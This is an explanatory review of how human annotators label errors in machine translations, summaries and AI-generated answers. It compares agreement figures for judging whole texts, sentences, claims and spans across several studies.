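Agreement can be low because annotators start or end their spans in different places. A team can check for this by expanding every mark to the full sentence that contains it and recalculating agreement. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) did this, and a version of F1 that gives credit for partial overlap rose for three kinds of passage, including background facts and rules. Alpha for unitising barely changed, which suggests that the annotators already agreed about most of the text and differed mainly at the edges.

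A clearer rule can remove much of this disagreement. *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023) describes five rounds in which annotators marked measured properties in text. Agreement dipped in the third round, mainly because they disagreed about how long a span should be. After they settled on a span length, alpha rose above 0.67 and stayed there in the final round.

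Annotators also mark different spans because they overlook some. One *CuRIAM* annotator left the cues "word" and "read" unmarked in one document but marked them in others. False marks lower overlap too. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 marks by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, and judged only 49 fully correct. Another 31 were wrong, and 17 were on a real problem but had the wrong category.

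Annotators who notice the same fault can also disagree about whether it is serious enough to mark. An awkward phrase might seem acceptable to one translator and a minor error to another. Kasner and colleagues check whether annotators' numbers of marks correlate across texts. That correlation would be perfect even if one annotator always made twice as many marks as the other, so a team should also compare each annotator's average number of marks.

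When an annotator leaves an error unmarked, it is hard to tell whether they missed it or didn't think it clear or serious enough to mark. *Beyond Prompts* provides some evidence from English–Russian translation. WMT's annotators marked only 12% of the errors that professional experts marked, but 62% of their marks matched an expert's, which fits either explanation. Of the errors that experts graded as major, another expert marked 65% and WMT's annotators marked 27%. A higher threshold for marking should mostly exclude small faults, so WMT's annotators probably overlooked many of the serious ones. The experts spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment, compared with about 68 seconds reported for WMT's annotators in 2025.

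The trial of Error Span Annotation supports the same conclusion. The original MQM annotators had marked over six times as many errors per segment as the people who repeated the task, and Kocmi and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the two groups. Greater strictness about small faults does not seem to explain the gap alone, because it should have given the original group a larger share of minor errors, and the mix of severities was similar across the campaigns.

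Finally, annotators may hold different values and so disagree about whether something is a fault at all, for instance when one person likes a joke and another finds it out of place. Values should be fairly stable, so a person who objects to jokes ought to mark them again on another day. Repeating the task with the same people, as Kocmi and colleagues did, therefore helps to distinguish differences in values from carelessness.

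In translation, taste may matter less than one would expect. The experts in *Beyond Prompts* agreed 70% of the time on which of two translations was more fluent and 67% of the time on which was more accurate. If differences in taste were the main cause of disagreement, they should have agreed less often on fluency than on accuracy. Open-ended answers leave more room for taste, particularly where annotators mark what they like and dislike.

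### Testing how much annotators miss

Riley and colleagues at Google tested directly for missed errors in their review experiment. They used news translations from WMT's 2023 data, with 247 segments translated from Chinese into English by 16 systems and 100 from English into German by 13. One "system" in each set was a human translator.

Three translators first marked every translation independently. For each document, the researchers then chose one of the three at random to review their own marks, while the other two reviewed each other's. The reviewers didn't know whose marks they were seeing. They could delete a mark, change its boundaries, category or severity, or add new ones. The table gives the results as percentages of the original number of marks, averaged over reviewers:

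| | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Another person's, Chinese–English | Another person's, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81% | 83% | 62% | 67% |
| Changed | 8% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Deleted | 11% | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Newly added | 30% | 41% | 59% | 55% |

When translators reviewed their own work, they added three to four times as many marks as they deleted. Riley and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a second look is finding errors missed in the first. People who have to review a text may instead feel they should find something, and so lower their threshold for marking an error.

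To check the quality of the new marks, the researchers compared annotators who had not seen each other's work, since marks made only to appear diligent should not match another person's. The researchers measured agreement with character-level F1, giving half credit when two annotators marked the same characters but chose different severities. They also measured how often two sets of marks led to the same verdict (better, worse or equal) on a pair of translations.

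| Measure | Language pair | Before review | After both sides reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level F1 | Chinese–English | 0.31–0.32 | 0.36–0.37 |
| | English–German | 0.32–0.35 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Same verdict on two translations | Chinese–English | 0.53–0.54 | 0.57 |
| | English–German | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Some of the rise in F1 may be due to chance. When annotators mark more text, their marks overlap more often by accident. If the share of text they mark went from 10% to 13%, random marking alone would add 0.03 to F1. But agreement on which translation was better also improved, which suggests that many of the added marks were real errors.

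F1 stayed below 0.4 even after review, so errors that annotators missed at first but could find on a second look explain only part of the disagreement. The rest presumably comes from differences over span boundaries, severity and the threshold for marking an error, and from errors that annotators missed both times.

The researchers planted the false errors mentioned earlier to test whether reviewers simply trusted the marks they were shown. Each false error was labelled as major, given a random category, and placed on one or two words that none of the three translators had marked. The researchers mixed the false errors with the real marks of the translator who had marked the most, to make the false ones less obvious.

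Reviewers deleted 82% of the false errors in Chinese–English and 71% in English–German, although the researchers had expected them to delete almost all. A few reviewers account for many of the false errors that were kept. The median reviewer kept 9% in Chinese–English and 14% in English–German, but one English–German reviewer kept 79%. A team that uses review to improve its labels could plant a few false errors in the same way to identify such reviewers. All the reviewers were professionals who regularly did MQM work, so less experienced annotators might accept more false errors.

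### Choosing an agreement figure

The right figure depends on what a team will do with the labels:

| Use of the labels | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems or responses | How often two annotators' scores put a pair in the same order |
| Finding sentences or responses that contain an error | Cohen's kappa for that unit, plus F1 on the flagged items |
| Showing an editor or a model where the errors are | Character-level F1, with a separate score for texts in which someone marked nothing |
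| Counting types of error | Agreement on the category where marks overlap |
| Recording people's opinions | The spread of labels and each person's consistency over time |

A team can still rank systems when annotators' spans overlap little. In *Beyond Prompts*, two experts reached an F1 of only 46% even when any overlap counted as a match, but their marks led to the same choice between two translations 75% of the time. That agreement doesn't help a developer who wants to train a model on exact spans, because the model would still learn from inconsistent boundaries. Converting those spans to sentences may be better, if annotators agree on the sentences.

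*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that correlation shows whether scores move together, not whether they match. If one annotator gives three translations 80, 60 and 40 and another gives them 60, 40 and 20, the correlation is perfect. Such scores are enough for ranking the translations, but not for deciding which ones score at least 60 and can go out without corrections.

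When labels record opinions, James suggests reporting the spread of the labels as well as an agreement coefficient, and looking for systematic differences between groups of annotators. If half the annotators like a joke and the other half don't, and everyone gives the same label a month later, the data are reliable even though kappa between the two halves is poor.

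## Experiments that judged the same answers as wholes and in parts

Most studies of agreement collected only one kind of label, so differences between their figures may come from the texts, the annotators or the formula for measuring agreement, rather than the kind of label. A fairer test is to have people judge the same texts both as wholes and in parts. Two studies did this in detail, one with long summaries and one with medical answers. Both reported higher agreement on factual accuracy when people judged the parts, but the size of the gain is uncertain in both.

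### Whole summaries and clauses

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first experiment in which people judged the same long summaries both as wholes and in parts. The paper also surveyed 162 earlier papers and found 44 in which people had judged long summaries. In 37 of these, annotators judged each summary as a whole.

Their own experiment measured faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports what the summary states. It used 120 summaries, typically over 200 words long. Some summarised science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and others summarised biomedical articles from the PubMed database. For each dataset, human writers and two language models wrote the summaries.

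Three annotators rated each summary as a whole. The SQuALITY ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, came from an earlier study. For PubMed, Krishna and colleagues hired three new annotators, who used a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers then split the same summaries at conjunctions and punctuation into units of roughly a clause. For each unit, three different annotators answered yes or no to whether the source supported it. A summary's score was the share of its units marked "yes".

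The table shows how far the three annotators' scores for a summary typically lay from their average, measured as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with the models prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

For SQuALITY, and for PubMed with copying restricted, both methods ranked the systems in the same order, with human writers first. On ordinary PubMed summaries, the model LongT5 scored higher than the human writers, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to how much it copied from the source. The matching rankings are only weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable, because each comparison had three sources of summaries.

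Clause labels also gave more precise results. Krishna and colleagues correlated the human scores with several automatic ones. On PubMed, the 95% confidence intervals for these correlations were 0.35 wide on average with whole-summary ratings and 0.15 with clause labels. The researchers obtained the intervals by repeatedly resampling the annotators, so the widths show how much the results depend on who did the annotating, but not on which summaries were in the test.

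### How much of the drop comes from averaging

An average of many yes/no labels varies less than a single rating, even if the labels are worthless. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, which is about right for this length, and annotators toss a coin for each. The standard deviation of their scores would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points out of 100. That is already below the 18.5 and 11.8 points for whole-summary ratings. If the annotators guessed "yes" 90% of the time, the standard deviation would be 6.7 points, almost exactly the SQuALITY figure.

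The annotators were clearly not guessing, since all three gave the same label to 82% of the SQuALITY clauses and 74% of the PubMed clauses, compared with 25% for coin tosses. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for SQuALITY and 0.53 for PubMed. The narrower confidence intervals also favour clause labels, because squeezing all the scores into a smaller range doesn't change their correlation with anything else. The clause scores therefore seem more dependable, but the fall in the spread between annotators from 18.5 to 6.8 exaggerates the improvement. Comparing that spread with the differences between summaries would be more informative.

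The rating scale also limits how small a visible disagreement can be. One step on a scale from 0 to 5 is worth 20 points. If two annotators choose 4 and the third chooses 3, the standard deviation is about 9 or 12 points, depending on the formula. The PubMed raters' 11.8 could therefore mean that one of them was usually one step away from the other two.

Finally, different people did the two tasks. The SQuALITY raters had helped to create the dataset, while the clause annotators had passed a test with planted errors. The largest drop in the table comes from this less controlled comparison. The PubMed comparison is better because the whole-summary raters were well qualified (two had PhDs in biomedical fields) and still differed more than the clause annotators.

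### Six physicians and 300 medical answers

*LONGQAEVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), whose framework is also called CQA-Eval, had the same people judge answers both as wholes and in parts. The study used 100 questions that patients had typed into a health service and collected three answers to each, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians worked in two groups of three, and each group judged the 150 answers to half of the questions.

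When judging whole answers, physicians rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the answer was correct, that it was relevant to the question and that it communicated risks. When judging parts, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted and answered the same three questions about that sentence. They judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. The physicians alternated between the two tasks in blocks, so they judged some answers as wholes first and others in parts first.

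Before measuring agreement, Bologna and colleagues reduced the five levels to three: agree, neutral and disagree. They also combined the sentence labels into one yes/no verdict per answer. A single incorrect sentence made the answer incorrect, while a single relevant sentence was enough to make it relevant, and likewise for risks. The table gives Randolph's kappa, with the percentage of matching labels that each value implies:

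| Criterion | Whole answer, three levels | Sentences, three levels | Sentences combined into yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 (83%) | 0.90 (93%) | 0.88 (94%) |
| Relevance | 0.71 (81%) | 0.32 (55%) | 0.29 (65%) |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 (49%) | 0.43 (62%) | 0.27 (64%) |

Bologna and colleagues recommend judging correctness sentence by sentence and relevance on the whole answer. They draw no firm conclusion about risks, on which agreement was low throughout.

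### What the kappas conceal

For risks, kappa depended heavily on the number of levels. Physicians' labels matched about equally often under both ways of handling the sentences (62% and 64%), but kappa was 0.43 with three levels and 0.27 with two, entirely because Randolph's kappa corrects more for chance when there are fewer levels. The paper also describes the whole-answer scale for risks as having three levels in one place and two in another. If it had two, the whole-answer kappa of 0.24 would mean that 62% of labels matched, about the same as for sentences.

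The physicians rated nearly every sentence correct, which inflates this kappa, as rare errors generally do. The three sources' average sentence scores for correctness ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. If 97% of the labels were "correct", two physicians labelling at random at that rate would agree 94% of the time, which is about what Bologna and colleagues observed. Fleiss' kappa could then be close to zero. The same calculation for whole answers, with an average score of about 0.88, gives a kappa of roughly 0.2.

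These estimates are crude because they treat average scores as shares of "correct" labels and ignore the neutral level. But they show that the physicians may have agreed no better on which sentences were wrong than on which answers were wrong. Krishna and colleagues' clause labels have less of this weakness. For SQuALITY, Fleiss' and Randolph's kappa were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.76.

The same effect may have favoured whole answers on relevance, because their scores were closer to the top of the scale. Even so, the gap between 81% and 55% is large, plausibly because the relevance of a single sentence is harder to judge. For example, one patient asked what causes ringworm, and the physician's answer ended with a sentence about antifungal drugs. Someone judging the whole answer can see that it addresses the question, but someone judging only the last sentence has to decide whether treatment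 is useful background or off topic. One annotator called the highlighted sentences "tricky" because they had to be read in context.

The two conditions also applied different standards. Reducing the scale to three levels merged "partially agree" with "agree", so a whole answer that a physician considered mostly correct counted as correct. When the sentence judgments were combined, one error was enough to fail the answer. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of judging sentences instead of whole answers with the effects of the scale and the rule for combining judgments.

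A small repeat test gave a different result on correctness. At the end of the study, each physician judged six answers again, both as wholes and sentence by sentence. They gave the same verdict on correctness 97.2% of the time for whole answers, equivalent to 35 out of 36 ratings, but only 86.4% of the time for sentences. They were also more consistent about relevance when judging whole answers, but less consistent about risks. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that six answers are too few to be conclusive.

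### Why the physicians' answers scored higher by sentence

Judging by sentence changed which source appeared most accurate:

| Source of answers | Average length in tokens | Correctness, whole | Correctness, by sentence | Relevance, whole | Relevance, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

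The physicians' answers ranked clearly last on correctness when annotators judged whole answers, but first when they judged one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues suggest that annotators mistake length and elaboration for accuracy when they judge a whole answer, and that judging single sentences reduces this bias.

That is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't vary length independently, and the figures fit it only partly. When judged as wholes, GPT-4's answers scored 0.14 higher on correctness than the physicians', though they were only 18 tokens longer on average. Llama's answers were 46 tokens longer than GPT-4's but scored only 0.01 higher. If length alone raised the scores, Llama's should have gained more.

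The annotators may instead have marked the physicians' answers down for what they left out. On ringworm, the physician wrote that fungi cause the infection, while GPT-4 also named the three main groups of fungi and explained how to prevent it. Every sentence of a brief answer can be true even if the whole answer seems incomplete. The study's definition of correctness doesn't mention completeness, but the annotators may have let one quality influence their rating of another, as those in Hosking and colleagues' study did. A third possibility is that the models' style sounded more authoritative.

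The sentence scores are fairer if annotators were rewarding length or tone when they judged whole answers, but if they were reacting to missing information, the sentence scores hid a real weakness. Researchers could test this by adding true but unnecessary sentences to some of the physicians' answers and useful missing facts to others, then having people rate them all as wholes.

### Time, effort and labelling only some of the text

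The physicians took an average of 239 seconds to judge a whole answer and 460 seconds to judge up to six of its sentences. This difference is much larger than the 9% that CH-Wang and colleagues found when they added span marking to a preference task. Their annotators chose which passages to mark, whereas the physicians had to answer three questions about every selected sentence.

At the end, the physicians rated the workload from 1 to 7:

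| | Whole answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Effort | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Success at the task | 6.00 | 6.33 |

The six participants found judging sentences harder but less frustrating than judging whole answers, though with so few people these differences could easily be due to chance. They were equally confident in their judgements on both tasks.

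Both teams also tested partial annotation by drawing random subsets from the labels they had collected. Krishna and colleagues found that scores based on half of the clauses had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores based on all of them. The paper's abstract gives only the upper figure. The spread between annotators rose by 30–40%. On PubMed, whole-summary ratings had a smaller spread than scores based on 30% of the clauses or fewer.

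Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave scores that correlated above 0.8 with those from rating six. On correctness and risks, the three-sentence scores also varied less between annotators than whole-answer ratings did.

These correlations are partly automatic, because the full set of labels includes the half. Even if every label were random noise, the average of three labels would correlate at about 0.7 with the average of all six. The equivalent for Kendall's tau is about 0.5, so the summary result is well above this baseline and the medical result only somewhat above it.

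Krishna and colleagues also gave each annotator a different random half of the clauses. Three annotators would together see seven out of eight clauses on average, while a single annotator would leave half the text unchecked. If one sentence in a six-sentence answer were wrong, an annotator who labelled three at random would miss the error half the time.

The savings in time are also less certain than the savings in labels. Bologna and colleagues expect rating three sentences to take about as long as rating a whole answer, which assumes that halving the sentences halves the time. But annotators still have to read the question and the full answer. In an experiment by Krishna and colleagues, annotators who worked without highlighting in the source took a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses of a summary, and 41 seconds per clause overall. They worked faster once they knew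 the source document, so leaving out half the clauses would save less than half the time.

### Whether one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful

People who judge a whole text may apply a looser standard than researchers assume. In many datasets of summaries, "faithful" is supposed to mean that the source supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people follow this rule when they give one label to a whole summary.

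The researchers had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four existing datasets. They combined each model's verdicts by taking either the minimum, which amounts to the one-error rule, or the mean, to see which matched the human labels more closely.

The mean had a higher correlation than the minimum for all five models in two of the datasets, and for three of the five in the other two. The differences were modest. For the largest model on HaluEval, the largest dataset, the correlation was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

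Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one wrongly flagged sentence is enough to change the minimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person check 492 sentences. The models disagreed with that person on between 10% and 29% of them, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers calculate that this rate is low enough for their conclusion to hold. A person also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful", and found that 61 were unfaithful. Some contained stray website text, especially in HaluEval, so the "faithful" label did not always come from someone excusing a small factual error.

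In a related study of long factual responses, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), software agents with checking tools picked the correct response more often than human annotators did, possibly because people get tired or run out of time.

Smaller units don't entirely remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared human labels on sentences with model verdicts on the separate claims in each sentence. The mean of the verdicts again matched the human labels better than the minimum did, and some sentences that people had called faithful contained an unsupported claim.

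Physicians in the medical study gave whole answers correctness scores equal to or lower than the sentence scores for all three sources. This doesn't fit the idea that people simply average over sentences, which should make whole-answer judgements more lenient than a strict count of errors. The result makes it more likely that the physicians were also reacting to something other than false sentences, such as missing detail or style.

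### High agreement with many missed errors

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) supports the finding that people agree more on small units, but it also shows that agreement can be high even when annotators miss many errors. The researchers had people check 96 language-model summaries of short stories in three ways. Freelancers labelled every sentence. Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and then discussed their disagreements. Another group of freelancers judged whole summaries after reading a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested.

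The researchers merged the results into a list of 60 unfaithful summaries:

| Method | Fleiss' kappa | Unfaithful summaries found |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, by sentence | 0.85 | 35 of 60 |
| Researchers, whole summaries | 0.27 | 43 of 60 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions, whole summaries | 0.23 | 50 of 60 |

The sentence annotators agreed almost perfectly, yet they found the fewest unfaithful summaries. The errors they missed were often small, such as attributing an insult to the wrong character.

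The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit being judged. The researchers had more experience and motivation than the freelancers, and their discussion happened after the kappa was calculated. The list of suggestions helped the third group find errors but also led them to accept false suggestions, which the researchers removed by hand. The merged list also counts as a real error anything the researchers or the sentence annotators flagged.

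The choice of annotators made a larger difference than whether they labelled whole summaries or sentences. In an early trial, Subbiah and colleagues asked two groups to label whole summaries. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk called 97% of them faithful, while freelancers from Upwork called 64% faithful. When Upwork freelancers later labelled sentences, 63.5% of the summaries came out as faithful, so changing the unit barely affected the total, although the rules for combining votes differed between the two rounds.

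### Sentences and documents in translation

Translation researchers had already compared judgments of whole texts with judgments of their parts, though usually with less control over who judged what. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) re-examined a test that had found no significant difference between human and machine translations. Their raters favoured the human translations more when judging documents than when judging sentences. The researchers suggest that some errors, such as the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, only become visible in context.

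Scoring whole documents may detect more, but people find it hard to agree on the scores. Castilho (2020), in *On the Same Page?*, had five professional translators judge machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese. They gave one score either to each sentence, shown alone and in random order, or to each document. When two translators scored how much of the meaning survived, they chose the same score for 47% and 63% of the sentences in the two test sets, but for only 44% and 25% of the documents. Results for fluency were mixed. The figures are only a rough guide, because different translators judged the sentences and the documents in each test set, and one translator reported being distracted.

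One golf article shows why it is difficult to give a whole text a single score. One translator said that its translation preserved little of the meaning, another said most and a third said all. They had noticed similar problems with golf terms but disagreed about how much those problems mattered to the article as a whole. Translators disagreed about isolated sentences for a different reason. One couldn't tell from the sentence alone whether "Hazard" was a footballer's name or an ordinary noun.

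*Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021), a follow-up, had eight translators score every sentence, either alone or with the full text in view. Most of the earlier difference in agreement disappeared. Fleiss' kappa for preserved meaning was 0.32 for isolated sentences and 0.29 with context in one test set, and 0.24 and 0.22 in the other. This suggests that the low agreement in the earlier study came mainly from giving a whole document one score, not from showing people the context. The translators also found problems easier to recognise with the full text available. Bologna and colleagues' method similarly keeps the context visible by highlighting a sentence within the complete answer.

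*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz et al., 2021) compared two WMT campaigns and found that showing the entire document on one screen increased agreement on document scores but took considerably more time.

A team might save that time by showing context only where a sentence needs it, but it would struggle to decide in advance which sentences annotators can safely judge in isolation. Kim (2025), in *Context is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, estimates that document-level judgment accounts for only about 10% of overall scores. But when three professional translators labelled how much context each of 809 sentences required, their average kappa was just 0.42. They disagreed most often over whether a sentence could stand alone or depended on the text around it.

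## Which quality criteria suit which unit of text

When six physicians judged the same medical answers both ways, their agreement on correctness was higher for single sentences, and their agreement on relevance was higher for whole answers. Four questions help to explain such differences and to choose a unit for criteria that nobody has tested:

1. Can an annotator point to the fault? "450 metres" is wrong in one place, but a dull answer may not contain any single dull phrase.
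2. Is the fault something present or something missing? Nobody can highlight the stairs that the Eiffel Tower answer leaves out.
3. Can someone judge the part without the rest? Anyone can check the tower's height on its own, but the repeated dates are a fault only because an earlier sentence gave them.
4. Do faults add up, or does the worst one decide? Ten awkward phrases are worse than one, but a single wrong drug dose can make an answer unusable however good the rest is.

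Small units suit faults that are present in the text and easy to point to. Missing content needs a label on the whole response. Annotators can label a part that makes sense only in context, as long as they see the text around it. The way faults combine mainly determines the rule for aggregating labels. It also affects how carefully annotators must work, because if the worst fault decides the verdict on the whole response, one missed error or false alarm changes that verdict.

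### Factual accuracy

Small units of text should suit factual accuracy, because an annotator can usually point to a false statement. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) showed in *FActScore* that even a sentence can be too large. They asked three systems, including ChatGPT, for short biographies. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. An annotator who has to label such a sentence true or false must either ignore the error or reject the correct part.

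The researchers therefore used single claims, which they called "atomic facts". A language model drafted the list of claims in each biography, and people corrected it. Other annotators then checked each claim against the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's score was the average share of claims that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT.

Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88–96% of claims, depending on the system. Unsupported claims were common, so these figures weren't inflated as they often are when errors are rare. Random labelling in the same proportions would have produced agreement on about 39–55% of claims, so kappa was roughly 0.7 to 0.9. This is good evidence that people can agree on facts claim by claim, although the task was favourable because biographies are full of specific statements and the annotators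 all used the same reference work. Even then, when the researchers re-examined 30 claims marked as unsupported, three of the labels were wrong, typically because the information was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page.

Claims have no natural boundaries. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which one method extracted an average of 20 claims per biography and another extracted 33. Claims also aren't fully independent. Some claims that Min and colleagues' annotators marked as irrelevant depended on an earlier false claim. For example, if a biography invents an award, a later claim about the award ceremony describes an event that never happened.

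### How claims lose their context

A claim cut out of a response can change its meaning or become impossible to check. *WildClaims* (2025) gives the example "It was released in 2010", where only the earlier conversation shows that "it" is the first iPad.

Replacing the pronoun with a name may not be enough to identify the person. In Gunjal and Durrett's example, a response about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. On its own, the claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" could match evidence about another Ann Jansson, so that a false statement would pass the check.

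Dates and conditions can also get lost. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses a sentence that gives France's population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. Shortening it to "France has a population of 64.5 million" makes the claim look wrong to anyone who checks it against a total that includes those departments.

The usual remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, which researchers call decontextualisation. Gunjal and Durrett do this with a language model in two steps. The model first identifies the claim's subject and considers whether other people or things share its name. If so, it chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. It then rewrites the claim, taking that detail from the response. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also lets its model return "Cannot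 be decontextualized" instead of a list of claims.

Adding too much context can make a claim fail because of an unrelated error. If the claim about the medal also gives Jansson's date of birth and the club she played for, a checker has to confirm those details too, and an error in either would make the whole claim fail. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend adding as little context as possible and choosing details that many sources mention.

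The researchers tested how often extra detail turns a supported claim into an unsupported one. They had a model write evidence that supported everything in a response except one side detail. With a loosely worded rewriting instruction, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, although the evidence still supported the original claim. With a stricter instruction, 3.9% did. The researchers then read these claims and found that 73% and 44% of them, respectively, contained unnecessary information. So about 10% and 2% of all claims had this error, or 6% on average. At a 6% rate, a response with 15 claims would have at least one such error about 60% of the time, if the errors were independent. The rate with ordinary sources is probably lower, because this evidence was designed to expose the problem.

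Liu and colleagues score each condition separately, which avoids the choice between too little and too much context. In the example about France, the population figure, the year and the exclusion of overseas departments each count as one unit, so an answer with the wrong year loses one point out of three. On 157 biographies, the scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for a method that uses self-contained sentences. The gain is small, and the human scores were based on atomic facts, which may favour a finer division.

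Claims seem to lose necessary context fairly rarely when a good model splits the response. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses and found 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text and one that misstated the response. Human annotators can avoid the problem if they see each claim highlighted in the full response. Rewriting claims to stand alone matters most when the checker, often software, has only the claim to work from.

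### Hallucinated spans

Annotators can also mark false words directly, without first splitting the text into claims. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected such marks for *RAGTruth* on nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from supplied documents. The annotators marked hallucinations, meaning content that contradicts the documents or has no basis in them, and labelled each as evident or subtle.

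In one example, a web page recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response advises going between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures". The numbers and the phrase both appear in the source, but combining them is an error, and the annotator's mark covers both.

Two people annotated each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time at the response level and 78.8% at the span level. About 43% of the responses contained a hallucination, so chance agreement on responses would be about 51%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.83. Annotators who search for spans can therefore agree well on which responses contain a hallucination, even if they disagree about the exact words. Annotators for Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest to build software that marks hallucinations in 14 languages, also disagreed a great deal about spans.

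Some of the disagreement in such projects may come from how hallucination is defined. If a response says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source documents don't mention payment, the statement may well be true. Niu and colleagues counted such statements as hallucinations but gave them an extra tag so that other researchers could remove them. A project that measures truth will need different labels for these spans than one that measures faithfulness to a source.

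Annotators who judge small units also still have to check them against the full source. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 18 people learned to judge whether long documents supported single sentences. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers suspect the documents' length made the task hard.

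How factual errors should be combined into a judgment of the whole response depends on the response's use. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which uses the question-answering part of the RAGTruth data, counts a response as hallucinated if it has even one marked span of any type. By this rule, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers were hallucinated, compared with 51.2% of those from the small model Llama-2-7B. The rule treats a slightly overconfident inference the same as an invented fact. That may be right for medical instructions, but for a biography the share of true claims is more informative.

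### Grammar and repetition

Grammatical errors are easy to mark, and an annotator usually needs only the sentence to recognise one. Repetition is also visible in the text, but the annotator has to know the earlier passage, so some schemes have people mark both places. In both cases, an editor can see from a short span what to change, and each additional fault makes the response worse.

Annotators agree less on such concrete faults than one might expect. Annotators of translations seldom marked the same grammatical errors. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had people mark grammatical errors, repetition and unclear pronouns in long summaries. Krippendorff's alpha for whether a sentence contained any of these was 0.22 among crowdworkers and 0.33 among experts. For segments of two to four sentences, it was 0.28 and 0.45. Short spans still suit grammar because they make correction easier,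 even though annotators often mark different ones.

### Relevance

An annotator can mark an irrelevant sentence, such as the one about Parisian cafés, but relevance also depends on the question and the rest of the answer. This is probably why the physicians agreed less about relevance when they judged single sentences.

Other evidence suggests that relevance is difficult to judge in parts. Shaib and colleagues had three professional editors mark irrelevant passages in articles and short answers. All three marked one passage about Roman and Renaissance surgery, but their agreement on relevance problems across the whole dataset was low (kappa = 0.17). In *RAGBench* (2024), a GPT model's labels matched human labels on 95% of spans for whether the source supported the response, but on only 78% for relevance. The 78% figure comes from a smaller sample and compares software with people, so it is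 only indirect evidence.

The safest choice is to judge relevance on the whole response and have annotators mark only obvious digressions. The marks help with editing, and the rating can reflect how much the digressions matter. For example, two irrelevant sentences are a nuisance in a long report but take up a large part of a five-sentence answer.

### Completeness and missing warnings

Annotators need to know what a response should contain to judge whether it is complete. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), ten annotators were shown questions on disputed issues, the model's responses and the arguments the model had received. They decided whether each response contained a hallucination and whether it had a coverage error, such as a missing argument.

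| | Krippendorff's alpha | Majority verdict matched the researchers' |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage error | 0.73 | 94% |
| Hallucination | 0.60 | 90% |

Annotators who had a list to compare against agreed at least as well on missing content as on invented content. Annotators of translations, who had a source text but no list, agreed much less on omissions. The tasks and measures are too different for a direct comparison, and everyone in the 2024 study had the list, so the list's effect remains unmeasured.

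If the response draws on supplied documents, annotators can assess completeness by marking spans in those documents rather than in the response. *RAGBench* labels which parts of the source are relevant to the question and which parts the response used. It defines completeness as the share of the relevant material that the response used, so omissions need no separate labels. The reliability of this measure depends on the relevance judgements.

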